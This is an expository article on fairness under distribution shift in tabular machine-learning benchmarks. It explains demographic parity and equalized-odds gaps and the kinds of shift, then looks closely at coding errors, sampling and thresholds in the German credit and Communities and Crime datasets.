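# Fairness under distribution shift in tabular benchmarks: German credit, Communities and Crime, and related datasets

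## Fairness gaps, dataset columns and kinds of distribution shift

Fairness under distribution shift concerns whether a machine learning model that treats groups equally on one dataset still does so on another. A lender, for example, might fit a model to its past loans and check that the approval rate is the same for men and women. A court might check that a risk score is wrong equally often for Black and white defendants. These results may not hold for next year's applicants or for defendants in another county. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, asked whether a predictor that is fair on one distribution remains fair on an unknown one that differs from it by a limited amount. As an illustration, they trained income classifiers on US state census data from 2014, applied them to data from 2018, and found that accuracy could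 fall while the difference between groups grew.

Researchers study fairness under distribution shift mostly on a few public tabular datasets, including German credit, Communities and Crime, Adult and COMPAS. For a long time, they tested fairness on these datasets without any shift. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, observed that most evaluations assume that training and test records come from the same distribution. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a similar criticism and defines a fair classifier as one whose behaviour stays the same when, for instance, the make-up of the protected groups changes. Most studies keep the older definitions of fairness and measure it on both the source (the distribution a model is trained on) and the target (the one it is tested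 or used on).

### The columns of a table and the three gaps

In a tabular dataset, each row is one record, usually a person, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. The model predicts from the features $X$, such as income, savings and length of employment. The label $Y$ is the recorded outcome it is trained to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. The sensitive attribute $A$, such as sex, age or race, divides the records into the groups that the researcher wants to compare. The model's prediction is $\hat Y$. In the lending examples below, $Y=1$ means that the borrower repays and $\hat Y=1$ means that the lender grants the loan.

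Even if a lender leaves the attribute $A$ out of its model, other columns often predict it, so the model may still use the same information indirectly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this problem redundant encoding. The attribute can also be continuous, and *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of the ethnic share of a district's population. To compare groups, an experimenter has to split such a column at a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects the results.

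With two groups, 0 and 1, the demographic parity gap is the difference in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}}=\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)\bigr|.$$

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose label is positive, that is, the difference in true positive rates:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{EOp}}=\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=1)\bigr|.$$

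In lending terms, it compares how often people who would repay get the loan. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. Write $\Delta_{\mathrm{FPR}}$ for the difference in false positive rates, which is the formula above with $Y=0$ in place of $Y=1$. The equalized odds gap combines the two, as either

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{EOp}}+\Delta_{\mathrm{FPR}}\quad\text{or}\quad\max(\Delta_{\mathrm{EOp}},\Delta_{\mathrm{FPR}}).$$

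Papers combine differences in true and false positive rates in different ways, so they can report different gaps for the same classifier. If two groups' true positive rates differ by 0.10 and their false positive rates by 0.06, the sum is 0.16 and the maximum is 0.10. Chen and colleagues sum over all pairs of groups and count each pair in both orders, which gives 0.32. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports the maximum.

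Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows. One objection is that equalized odds assumes the recorded labels are correct. Tang and Zhang make this assumption explicitly, treating the recorded data as unbiased and judging only the prediction.

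All three gaps depend only on the joint distribution of $A$, $Y$ and $\hat Y$. Each gap is therefore a property of a model and a population together, and it can change when the population changes even if the lender leaves every coefficient untouched. To compute the demographic parity gap on new applicants, a lender needs only their features and groups. The other two gaps also require outcomes, which are known only months or years later, and never for applicants who were refused.

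### Two factorizations and five kinds of shift

The joint distribution of features, group and label factors in two ways that matter here:

$$P(X,A,Y)=P(X,A)\,P(Y\mid X,A)=P(A,Y)\,P(X\mid A,Y).$$

Both equalities hold for any data. A distribution shift means that the joint distribution on the source, $P_s$, differs from the one on the target, $P_t$, and particular shifts are named by which factor changes and which stays the same. Source data alone cannot establish that a factor stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) bases the choice of factorization on the direction of causation. It uses the first factorization where the features cause the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and the second where the label causes the features, as when a disease produces symptoms. Lending fits either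 description, since low income causes missed payments but an unreliable borrower also leaves traces in a credit file.

Under covariate shift, $P(X,A)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X,A)$ does not. For example, a lender opens branches in a poorer region, where applicants have lower incomes, but applicants with the same income and debts repay as often as before. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) treats the group as a covariate, as the formula does, so the chance of repayment for applicants with the same income and debts may differ between groups but must not change between source and target.

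Label shift belongs to the second factorization, with the overall share of each label changing while the distribution of features given the label stays fixed. For example, the lender enters a market where 10% of borrowers default instead of 5%, but defaulters have the same mix of features as before, and so do borrowers who repay. Fairness papers usually assume this stability within each group, which means that $P(X\mid A,Y)$ stays fixed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) lets the base rate $P(Y=1\mid A)$ change by a different amount in each group, as when a downturn hits the trades in which one group mostly works. It proves that equalized odds still holds after such a change, but that demographic parity in general does not.

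In concept shift, the chance of a label given the features changes. For example, after interest rates rise, people with the same incomes and debts as last year's borrowers may default more often. If $P(X,A)$ stays exactly the same, a fixed rule still approves the same share of each group, so the demographic parity gap does not change. The other two gaps can change because different people now repay. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor into a decision process can itself cause this shift, changing the relation between features and outcome without changing the features. For instance, a bank that offers easier terms to borrowers whom the model marks as risky changes how often those borrowers repay.

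Demographic shift is a change in $P(A)$ alone. For example, an advertising campaign might raise women's share of applicants from 30% to 50% without otherwise changing the characteristics of the women or the men who apply. If the rule is fixed, this strict form of shift leaves all three gaps unchanged, because each gap compares rates within groups, regardless of group size. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) study a harder problem in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, where the attribute that shifts can differ from the one used in the fairness test. The population might shift by race, for instance, while the test compares the sexes. The racial mix within each sex then changes, so each sex's error rates can change even though nothing has changed within any race.

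Dependence shift is a change in the association between $A$ and $Y$. Suppose that men and women each make up half of a lender's borrowers, and that 80% of the men and 60% of the women repay. In the target both rates are 70%. The share of women is the same and so is the overall repayment rate, but the link between sex and repayment has gone. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, measure that link with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which for two binary columns is

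$$\rho=\frac{P(Y{=}1,A{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}0)-P(Y{=}1,A{=}0)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)\,P(A{=}1)\,P(A{=}0)}}.$$

In the example, $\rho$ falls from about 0.22 to zero. When the overall shares of groups and labels stay fixed, $\rho$ is proportional to the difference between the two base rates. Roh and colleagues also illustrate the harm with a toy case. A classifier sacrifices some accuracy to reach demographic parity on training data in which one group has more positive labels. At deployment the labels are evenly spread, and the classifier loses its parity without regaining the accuracy.

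These names are not standard, so it is safer to compare two papers by their formulas than by their titles. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that defined covariate shift by an unchanged $P(Y\mid X)$, another that defined it by a changed one, and one that gave two conflicting definitions. In the fairness literature, the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses "dependence shift" for what Roh and colleagues call correlation shift, and it formally defines covariate shift as any change in $P(X)$, with no condition on what stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases where the distribution of the features stays the same, but Barrainkua and colleagues note that others use it for a change in almost any conditional distribution. Some changes fit none of the usual categories. According to *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under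 Data Bias* (2023), under-representation of a group, as that paper models it, changes both $P(X,A)$ and $P(X\mid Y,A)$, so it is neither covariate shift nor label shift.

### A fixed rule whose gap opens

A fairness gap can appear even when the decision rule stays the same, as an invented example shows. A lender receives 1,000 applications from people over 30 and 1,000 from people under 30. It classifies each applicant's income as low or high and approves everyone with a high income, using no other feature. In both age groups, and in both the source and target data, 40% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants would repay. In the source data, half of each group has a low income. Wages then fall for younger people before the target period, so 700 of the 1,000 younger applicants have low incomes in the target data, while the older group is still evenly split.

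| | Older, source and target | Younger, source | Younger, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| High income, all approved | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Would repay (base rate) | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 67% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |

The demographic parity gap rises from zero on the source to 0.20 on the target. The equal opportunity gap rises from zero to about 0.21. Among younger applicants who would repay, 400 of 600 get a loan on the source and 240 of 520 do on the target. The equalized odds gap on the target is 0.33 if the gaps in true and false positive rates are added, and 0.21 if only the larger one is used.

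This is a covariate shift of the kind that Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, call asymmetric: one group's features move, the other's do not, and $P(Y\mid X,A)$ stays fixed. They expect it when the training data include few members of a group and cover only part of its range. The same numbers also meet the definition of a dependence shift, since the base rates were equal and now differ by eight points. The overall repayment rate has dropped from 60% to 56%, but this is not a label shift, because the features given the label have moved too. Among younger people who would repay, the share with low incomes has risen from 33% to 54%. The five kinds of shift can overlap, and a change in one factor of the first factorization will usually change both factors of the second.

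The lender could not have detected the problem from the source data, because all three gaps there were exactly zero. Singh and colleagues point out more generally that imposing a fairness constraint on source data does not by itself ensure fairness on the target. Preserving accuracy on the target does not ensure fairness there either. In a simulation, they predicted flu from body temperature, exposure risk and age group at sites that differed in how well staff measured temperature and in how many patients were children. A classifier that ignored temperature, whose meaning changed between sites, kept its accuracy everywhere but violated equalized odds more than the ordinary classifier did. Accuracy and fairness both held up only when they combined the stable features with a fairness constraint. The data were synthetic and the researchers knew the causal graph, whereas a lender usually knows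 much less.

### Constructed and natural shifts

Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace most shifts in real-world data to two causes. The first is selection, where the training records are not a representative sample of the people the model will be used on. This routinely happens in credit scoring, because applicants whom an earlier model rejected leave no repayment record for the next model to learn from. The second is a change of time or place. Experimenters can reproduce such differences in a public dataset in two ways.

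An experimenter makes a constructed shift by resampling or altering a single dataset. Giguere and colleagues did this with Adult, a table of US census records. They treated the table as the whole population, drew training sets from it uniformly, and evaluated the models under new group proportions that they chose. They wanted to be sure that when an algorithm broke its fairness guarantee, the cause was the algorithm and not a shift that violated its assumptions. Because they knew both distributions, they could also compute the true gaps exactly. Other experimenters alter the feature values, or set the strength of the shift with a single number and raise it step by step.

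A natural shift comes from records of different years, places or institutions. Roh and colleagues vary the association between group and label in synthetic data, but they also train on Adult, from the 1990s, and test on census records from the 2010s. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 prediction tasks, each with its own shift, and finds that the loss of performance is strongly related to the size of the shift in the label distribution. The census offers the most material. *ShapShift* (2026) splits each of five census tasks by year and by location, covering five years, the 50 states and Puerto Rico, giving 255 distributions and 32,385 possible pairs per task.

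The line between natural and constructed shifts is not sharp. *ShapShift* describes choosing two of its state-years as simulating a shift, while *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the same sort of choice a natural shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) creates artificial mixtures of real people by combining, in set proportions, the two populations that come with each of twelve TableShift datasets. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) divides a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, which is clearly a natural shift. It also divides Taiwanese credit card clients by education. Those records are also real, but the split does not follow a change of year, place or institution, so the shift is constructed under the definition above.

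In a natural shift, several factors change at once. Barrainkua and colleagues think that most real shifts combine the simple kinds, so when a gap widens between 2014 and 2018, it is hard to tell which factor widened it. A constructed shift isolates one factor, but the shift may never occur in real lending. *Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for predicting numerical outcomes, argues for real shifts because success on synthetic ones does not ensure robustness in the real world. The dataset often determines which kind a researcher can use. German credit has a thousand loan records with no date or branch attached, so researchers have to construct any shift they want to study in it.

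## The German credit data

German credit is a table of 1,000 consumer loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. Each row describes one borrower, with 20 predictors and a label for whether the borrower kept to the contract. The label is good for 700 credits and bad for 300. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found that 35 used German credit, third behind Adult (118) and COMPAS (81). *Representation Fidelity* (2026) chose it over Adult and COMPAS because it has a single real-world task and a manageable number of features, but acknowledged that the data come from the 1970s and contain too many bad credits.

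### The loans and the label

Walter Häußler first used the data in the late 1970s, in a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. He worked at Hypo Bank, so Fabris and colleagues think the loans most likely came from there. The commonly used version is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), named after Statlog, a European project that compared classification algorithms. The original documentation file, preserved as WU Vienna's *German Credit data*, lists the Hamburg statistician Hans Hofmann as the source but does not include dates, the bank's name or a description of the sampling.

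The 20 predictors, 13 categorical and seven numerical, cover the loan (its purpose, amount and duration), the borrower's finances (checking account, savings, property, earlier credits) and personal circumstances such as housing, job, age and marital status. There is no income column, although *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists income among the table's contents. The closest column gives the instalment as a share of disposable income, in four bands. The loan amounts were transformed before release with an unknown function that kept their order, so a larger figure still means a larger loan, but the actual difference between two loans can't be determined.

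The label records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. According to Fabris and colleagues, "bad" covers everything from late payment to outright default, so a model trained on this label predicts any repayment problem, not only default. The data include only people who passed a clerk's screening and received credit, and applicants who failed the screening are missing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), like many papers, nevertheless describes the rows as loan applicants.

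### The 2019 correction

In November 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping donated a corrected version to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *South German Credit* (2019). It describes the same borrowers but fixes severe errors in the 1994 entry's code list, which defines the values in each categorical column. Fabris and colleagues point out that these errors do not affect a classifier's numerical results, because the algorithm receives the same values whatever they stand for. The errors do affect anyone who interprets the columns, including fairness researchers, who have to interpret at least one.

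The checking account column shows how misleading the 1994 code list can be. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, used that list and reported that 88.3% of people without a checking account were good customers, while about half of those with an overdrawn account were bad. An older German code table, the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, gives 348 good and 46 bad credits, or 88.3% good, for borrowers who held at least 200 marks in their account or had their salary paid into it. For people without an account, it gives 139 good credits and 135 bad. So the 1994 list describes the borrowers with the healthiest accounts as having no account, and those without an account as overdrawn.

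For fairness research, the most damaging error is in the column that combines marital status with sex. In the data, women who are divorced, separated or married share code 2 with single men. The 1994 list gives the two groups separate codes, which makes the column appear to identify each borrower's sex. The UCI Machine Learning Repository therefore states in the corrected entry that sex cannot be recovered from the column. It adds that widowed women are hard to place because no female category mentions them.

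### What the reported gender gap compares

Most papers still split this column into men and women. Le Quy and colleagues count 690 men, 27.7% of them with bad credit, and 310 women, 35.2% with bad credit. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) has the same group sizes and reports 191 defaults among the men and 109 among the women. Under this conventional coding, that leaves 499 good credits for "male" and 201 for "female".

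The Hamburg code table makes it possible to check who these people are, because it lists single men and non-single women separately. Its percentages, multiplied by 300 bad and 700 good credits, come out at whole numbers of people apart from rounding:

| Borrowers | Code in the data | Good | Bad | Share bad | Conventional coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, divorced or separated | 1 | 30 | 20 | 40.0% | male |
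| Women, divorced, separated or married | 2 | 72 | 34 | 32.1% | female |
| Men, single | 2 | 129 | 75 | 36.8% | female |
| Men, married or widowed | 3 | 402 | 146 | 26.6% | male |
| Women, single | 4 | 67 | 25 | 27.2% | male |

The two rows with code 2 add up to the 201 good and 109 bad credits of the "female" group. Of those 310 borrowers, 204 are single men. The "male" group contains all 92 single women. Grouping the borrowers by actual sex gives bad credits for 59 of 198 women (29.8%) and 241 of 802 men (30.0%). The correlation between group and label, computed with the formula Roh and colleagues use for dependence shift, is about 0.08 under the conventional coding and practically zero for actual sex. So the 7.5 percentage points that papers report as a gender gap come mostly from a difference between single and married men.

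The documentation page *credit* (2019), for a version of the data in a package for the statistics program R, reports a third count, 402 women and 598 men. These are the numbers you get by counting everyone with code 2 or code 4 as a woman. The group of 402 includes all the women, but it still includes the 204 single men. With this count, the gap would be 5.6 points.

None of this lets a researcher measure a classifier's gap between men and women, because the Hamburg figures are totals and the public rows do not show which borrowers with code 2 are women. Suppose a rule approves exactly half of the borrowers with each code. Its demographic parity gap is zero under the conventional coding. But the 155 approved borrowers with code 2 could include anywhere from none to all 106 of the women with that code. Adding the 46 approved single women gives between 46 and 152 approvals for 198 women, or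 23% to 77%. As the rate for women rises across that range, the rate for men falls from 57% to 43%. The true gap could be as large as 33 points in either direction.

Fabris and colleagues call experiments with this variable "noisy at best" and say that fairness research should not use it. They argue that people still use it because the correction has not reached them, as the 1994 entry remains online with its old code list. Convention also plays a part. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) follows earlier work in building a binary gender column, and even includes a category for single women, although no record has that code in the 1994 coding. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) takes its 690 men and 310 women from a preprocessed copy on Kaggle that no longer shows the original codes. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) justifies choosing sex by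 citing European and German anti-discrimination law, which is a good reason to want the attribute, but this column does not record it.

### Age and foreign workers

Age is the better choice, since the table records it in years. Researchers usually divide it at 25, and *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) is one of several papers that use a young and an old group alongside sex. The groups are unequal in size, and the third attribute in the table below, foreign worker status, is more lopsided still:

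| Attribute | Group | Good | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 or under | 110 | 80 | 42.1% |
| | Over 25 | 590 | 220 | 27.2% |
| Foreign worker | Yes | 33 | 4 | 10.8% |
| | No | 667 | 296 | 30.7% |

The age gap of 15 points is about twice the supposed gender gap. Part of it may come from how the threshold of 25 was chosen. *FairContrast* (2025) uses 25 because earlier work had identified that split as the one with the greatest potential for discrimination. The largest gap found by trying many thresholds on a thousand records will tend to be larger than the gap at the same threshold among new borrowers. Papers also differ on where they place people who are exactly 25. Le Quy and colleagues put them in the younger group, while *Be Intentional About Fairness!* puts them in the older one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* instead uses four age bands,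 under 30, 30 to 40, 40 to 50 and over 50.

The 1994 code list swaps the two values for foreign workers, so 963 of the 1,000 borrowers appear to be foreign workers when only 37 were. The column's German name, *gastarb*, stands for *Gastarbeiter*, the guest workers whom West Germany recruited from abroad. The error doesn't change the absolute gap between the two groups, but it reverses the direction of the disadvantage. A researcher using the old list would find that foreign workers had bad credits almost three times as often as others, when the reverse is true.

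Even when coded correctly, the foreign worker group is too small for most purposes. Only four foreign workers had bad credits, so changing the decision for one of them moves the group's false positive rate by 25 points. A test set of 300 records would contain about one of the four, and sometimes none, which leaves the equalized odds gap undefined. The data also have a selection problem because they cover only granted loans. The bad rate was 11% for foreign workers and 31% for others, which could mean that foreign workers were more reliable borrowers or that the bank lent only to the safest of them. We cannot tell which from these records.

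### Costs and oversampling

The 1994 documentation comes with a cost matrix. Accepting a bad credit costs 5, refusing a good one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a borrower's chance of being bad is $p$, then accepting costs $5p$ on average and refusing costs $1-p$. Acceptance is cheaper when

$$5p<1-p,\qquad\text{that is, when }p<\tfrac16\approx 16.7\%.$$

On the table as it stands, accepting everyone would cost 1,500 and refusing everyone would cost 700. Accuracy ranks the two policies the other way, since accepting everyone is right 70% of the time and refusing everyone 30%. Many papers report accuracy, and the usual classifiers do not improve much on accepting everyone. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* reports 73.7% for logistic regression and 69.4% for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

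The 30% share of bad credits was a choice of whoever drew the sample. The corrected entry describes the table as a stratified sample in which bad credits are heavily oversampled, which makes it easier for a model to learn what they look like. It gives no figure for the bank's real rate, so the rates below are illustrations. Let $\pi_s=0.30$ be the share of bad credits in the table (the source) and $\pi_t$ the share among all the bank's borrowers (the target). Let $p_s$ be the risk that a well-calibrated model trained on the table assigns to a borrower. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a borrower is bad are the overall odds of a bad credit multiplied by how much more common the borrower's features are among bad credits than among good ones. Oversampling changes only the overall odds. The corrected risk $p_t$ therefore satisfies

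$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\times\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

If 5% of the bank's loans really went bad, the last factor would be $(0.05/0.95)/(0.30/0.70)\approx 0.123$. A borrower to whom the model gives a 50% risk has odds of 1, which become 0.123 after the correction, and so a real risk of about 11%. By the cost matrix the bank should lend to this person, although the uncorrected figure is three times the limit. Solving for the value of $p_s$ at which $p_t$ equals one sixth gives the cutoff to apply to the uncorrected risk:

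| Assumed real share of bad credits | Real risk when the model gives 50% | Accept if the model's risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no correction) | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% | 44% |
| 5% | 11% | 62% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 81% |

The common practice of approving everyone with a predicted risk below 50% matches the documented costs only if the real share of bad credits was about 8%. The cutoff also affects the fairness gaps, because very different people are approved at 17% than at 62%. Two papers that train the same model on this table can therefore report different gaps if only one applies the cost matrix or corrects for the sampling.

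The correction assumes that the sample was random within the good credits and within the bad ones. If the bank had preferred certain kinds of bad loan, such as complete defaults over late payments, the features of bad borrowers in the table would differ from those at the bank, and no single factor could correct the difference. Under this assumption, the change from the table to the bank's own borrowers is strictly a label shift, with $P(X,A\mid Y)$ fixed. Borrowers with the same features go bad less often at the bank than in the table, so this is not a covariate shift, and a method that only reweights the features would not correct it.

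This shift also changes the apparent size of the differences between groups. If the real rate of bad credits is 5%, each bad record should be weighted by one sixth and each good one by about 1.36. The share of bad credits then falls from 42.1% to 8.2% among people aged 25 or under, and from 27.2% to 4.4% among older people. The difference shrinks from 15 points to less than 4, even though the younger group's relative risk rises. A rule that approves 80% of good and 40% of bad borrowers in both age groups has an equalized odds gap of zero both in the dataset and at the bank. Its demographic parity gap, however, is 6 points in the dataset and 1.5 points at the bank. Asiaee and Aryan's result on changing base rates therefore applies even between this dataset and the bank that produced it.

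### The shifts that the table allows

German credit contains no natural shift. All the loans come from one bank. The table has no loan dates within the three years, so researchers cannot compare borrowers from before and after the oil crisis of autumn 1973. The published columns include how long the borrower had lived at the current address, but no postcode or branch.

Several papers have nevertheless used German credit as an example of a real-world shift, with the 1994 table as the source and Grömping's version as the target. They study recourse, which is advice to a refused applicant about what to change to be approved, and whether it still works after the lender updates its model. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) calls the difference between the two versions a data correction shift. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) adopted the idea, as did *Learning-Augmented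 Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024).

But the two versions contain the same people, loans and outcomes, so the population does not change between them. A model's inputs can differ when a column's categories have been renumbered. This is a realistic problem for a lender that changes its software, and advice that depends on those numbers may well fail. *Robust Bayesian Recourse* (2022) trained on four columns: loan duration, amount, age and the combined status column. The first three are quantities, so they have no category codes to correct. Accuracy was 67% on the original version and 66% on the corrected one. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, was 0.60 on both. For a change over time, the same paper used loans to small businesses from 1987 to 2014, which it could divide at 2006.

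Researchers usually construct shifts within German credit by biased sampling or by adding noise to the features, and these shifts inherit the faults of the columns they use. If someone resamples the table to imitate a demographic shift, raising the share of rows labelled as women from 31% to 50%, the share of single men rises from 20% to 33%, while the share of actual women rises only from 20% to 24%.

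## The Communities and Crime data

Communities and Crime is a table of 1,994 communities in the United States, from towns of about 10,000 people to New York City. Each row gives a community's number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents and 122 predictors, most of them from the census. Unlike German credit, the table has a column for the state, so researchers can use it to study a natural distribution shift between states. The crime rate and the racial shares of the population are continuous, so researchers who want to test a classifier have to choose thresholds that define the label and the groups.

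### Sources and missing communities

Michael Redmond built the table from three sources: the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments called LEMAS (Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics), and the FBI's crime reports for 1995. The features are therefore five years older than the crimes they are used to predict. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), the table includes any attribute with a plausible connection to crime. The outcome is the total of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults.

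Redmond left out communities that did not appear in both the census and the crime data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), a version with the original units, has 2,215 communities, but 221 of them have no violent crime rate. Of these, 208 have no figure for rapes, which some states disagreed over how to count, and nearly all the rest lack a count of assaults. Removing the 221 leaves the 1,994 communities in the usual version.

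Many of the missing communities are in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. These states account for 214 of the 513 Midwestern communities in the larger version, so the smaller version that is usually used represents the Midwest poorly. The larger version covers 47 states and the District of Columbia, while Le Quy and colleagues count 46 states in the smaller one, so at least one state is missing entirely.

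### The police columns

LEMAS covered every police department with at least 100 officers, but only a random sample of smaller ones. As a result, 1,675 of the 1,994 communities (84%) have no values in 22 police columns. These include the number of officers, the police budget, the number of requests for police, the officers' race, and how closely the force's racial make-up matches the community's.

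Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier papers in dropping every column with a missing value, which leaves 99 of the 122 predictors. This removes the 22 police columns and a column on the income of people of "other" heritage, which has just one missing value. The model then has almost no data on policing, although some police columns are correlated with the outcome. Among the communities with police data, the violent crime rate has a correlation of 0.54 with the share of Black officers and −0.46 with the racial match between police and residents.

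One police column, the share of officers assigned to drug units, remains after a researcher drops the incomplete columns, because it has no missing values. This is suspicious, since it comes from the same survey as the incomplete police columns. In the unscaled version, its average over all 2,215 communities is 0.98%, but the 343 communities with police data have on average 26 drug officers in a force of 499, or about 5%. If the column contains a zero for every community without police data, the average among the other 343 would be 6.3%, which is much closer to 5%. The zeros therefore probably mean "no data" in most cases. A model can then use the column to recognise places with large police forces, even after the researcher has tried to remove the incomplete data.

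Dropping incomplete rows is worse. *us_crime* (Redmond, 2014), a copy of the table on OpenML, lists 1,871 rows with at least one missing value, which leaves only 123. Of the 319 communities with police data, about 196 are therefore lost, mainly because they lack a county or community code, which is useless for prediction.

Dropping the rows with those codes also changes the population, from mostly small towns to mostly cities, before the experimenter introduces any deliberate shift. In the unscaled version, the smallest police force with data has 65 officers and the median force has 173. At the median strength of 196 officers per 100,000 people, a force of 173 would serve about 88,000 residents, whereas the median community in the whole table has about 23,000.

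### How the features were scaled

In the usual version, every numeric column runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Values more than three standard deviations above the column's average become 1, and values more than three below it become 0. The scaling mostly preserves ratios within a column, so a community with twice the population has about twice the scaled value.

The scaling sets every violent crime rate more than three standard deviations above the mean to 1. The mean is 589 per 100,000 and the standard deviation is 615, so the cutoff is roughly 2,430. The community with the highest rate in the table, 4,877, has the same scaled value as one with half that rate.

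Values in different columns are not comparable either. In the unscaled version, income per person averages \$16,568 for white residents and \$11,019 for Hispanic residents, but the scaled averages are 0.37 and 0.39, which puts Hispanic residents slightly ahead. In the columns for racial shares, a scaled difference of 0.1 is about 5 percentage points of the population for Black residents but only 1.6 points for Asian residents. Adding the same amount of noise to every scaled column therefore produces a much larger real change in some columns than in others.

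### Places and people

A fairness gap on this table measures how differently a model treats two groups of communities. For example, a model might label communities with many Black residents as high-crime more often than other communities. The gap does not measure how the model treats Black and white people, because the table has no data about individuals. The table also does not record the race of offenders or victims.

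Drawing conclusions about individuals from such averages is called the ecological fallacy. The correlation of 0.63 between the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate is a fact about communities, but it is easily misread as one about Black people. In an invented example, one town has a minority share of 10%, and 1% of its residents become victims of a crime each year. Another town has a minority share of 40% and a victim rate of 3%. Within each town, everyone has the same risk. But a straight line through the two towns gives a victim rate of 0.33% for a town with no minority residents and 7% for a town with only minority residents. Someone who read these as individual risks would wrongly conclude that members of the minority were 21 times as likely as other residents to become victims.

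A fairness gap can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model flags communities for extra patrols, and that there are four communities of 10,000 people each:

| Community | Group | Black residents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Higher Black share | 5,000 | yes |
| B | Higher Black share | 400 | no |
| C | Lower Black share | 100 | yes |
| D | Lower Black share | 100 | no |

The model flags half of the communities in each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But 5,100 of the 5,600 Black residents (91%) live in a flagged community, compared with 43% of everyone else, a gap of 48 points between residents. The usual calculation also gives each community equal weight, so New York City, with 7.3 million residents, counts as much as a town of 10,000.

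According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the FBI warns that using its data to evaluate communities is over-simplistic because many relevant factors are missing. For example, the crime rate divides all crimes by the number of residents, so a town with many visitors will have a higher rate than a similar town with few. A model that labels a beach resort as high-crime may therefore be predicting tourism. The figures also cover only crimes that the police recorded.

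### From rates to labels and groups

Many researchers keep the crime rate continuous. Fabris and colleagues list nine papers that use the table for fair regression, where the model predicts the rate itself, and seven that use it for ordinary fair classification. An example in RDocumentation's *communities.and.crime*, written for the R package fairml, also keeps the sensitive attributes continuous, using the share of Black residents and the share of residents born abroad. Since there are no groups to compare, the method limits how much of the variation in the predictions these two columns can explain, here to 5%.

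For classification, the crime rate is commonly split at the median. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) used this split to compute fairness certificates in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*. They derived the groups from the racial shares but did not state the cutoff. Wang and colleagues (2022) set the cutoffs for both the crime rate and the groups at the top 30%. Le Quy and colleagues labelled a community high-crime if its scaled crime rate was above 0.7, and split the groups at a scaled Black share of 0.06.

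| Source | Crime rate | Sensitive attribute | Share labelled high-crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Cut at the median | | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cut at the top 30% | Cut at the top 30% | 30% |
| Le Quy and colleagues | Cut at 0.7 (scaled) | Black share, cut at 0.06 (scaled) | 6% |
| Sinigaglia and colleagues | Cut at the median | Derived from racial shares | 50% |
| RDocumentation | No cut | Black and foreign-born shares, no cut | none |

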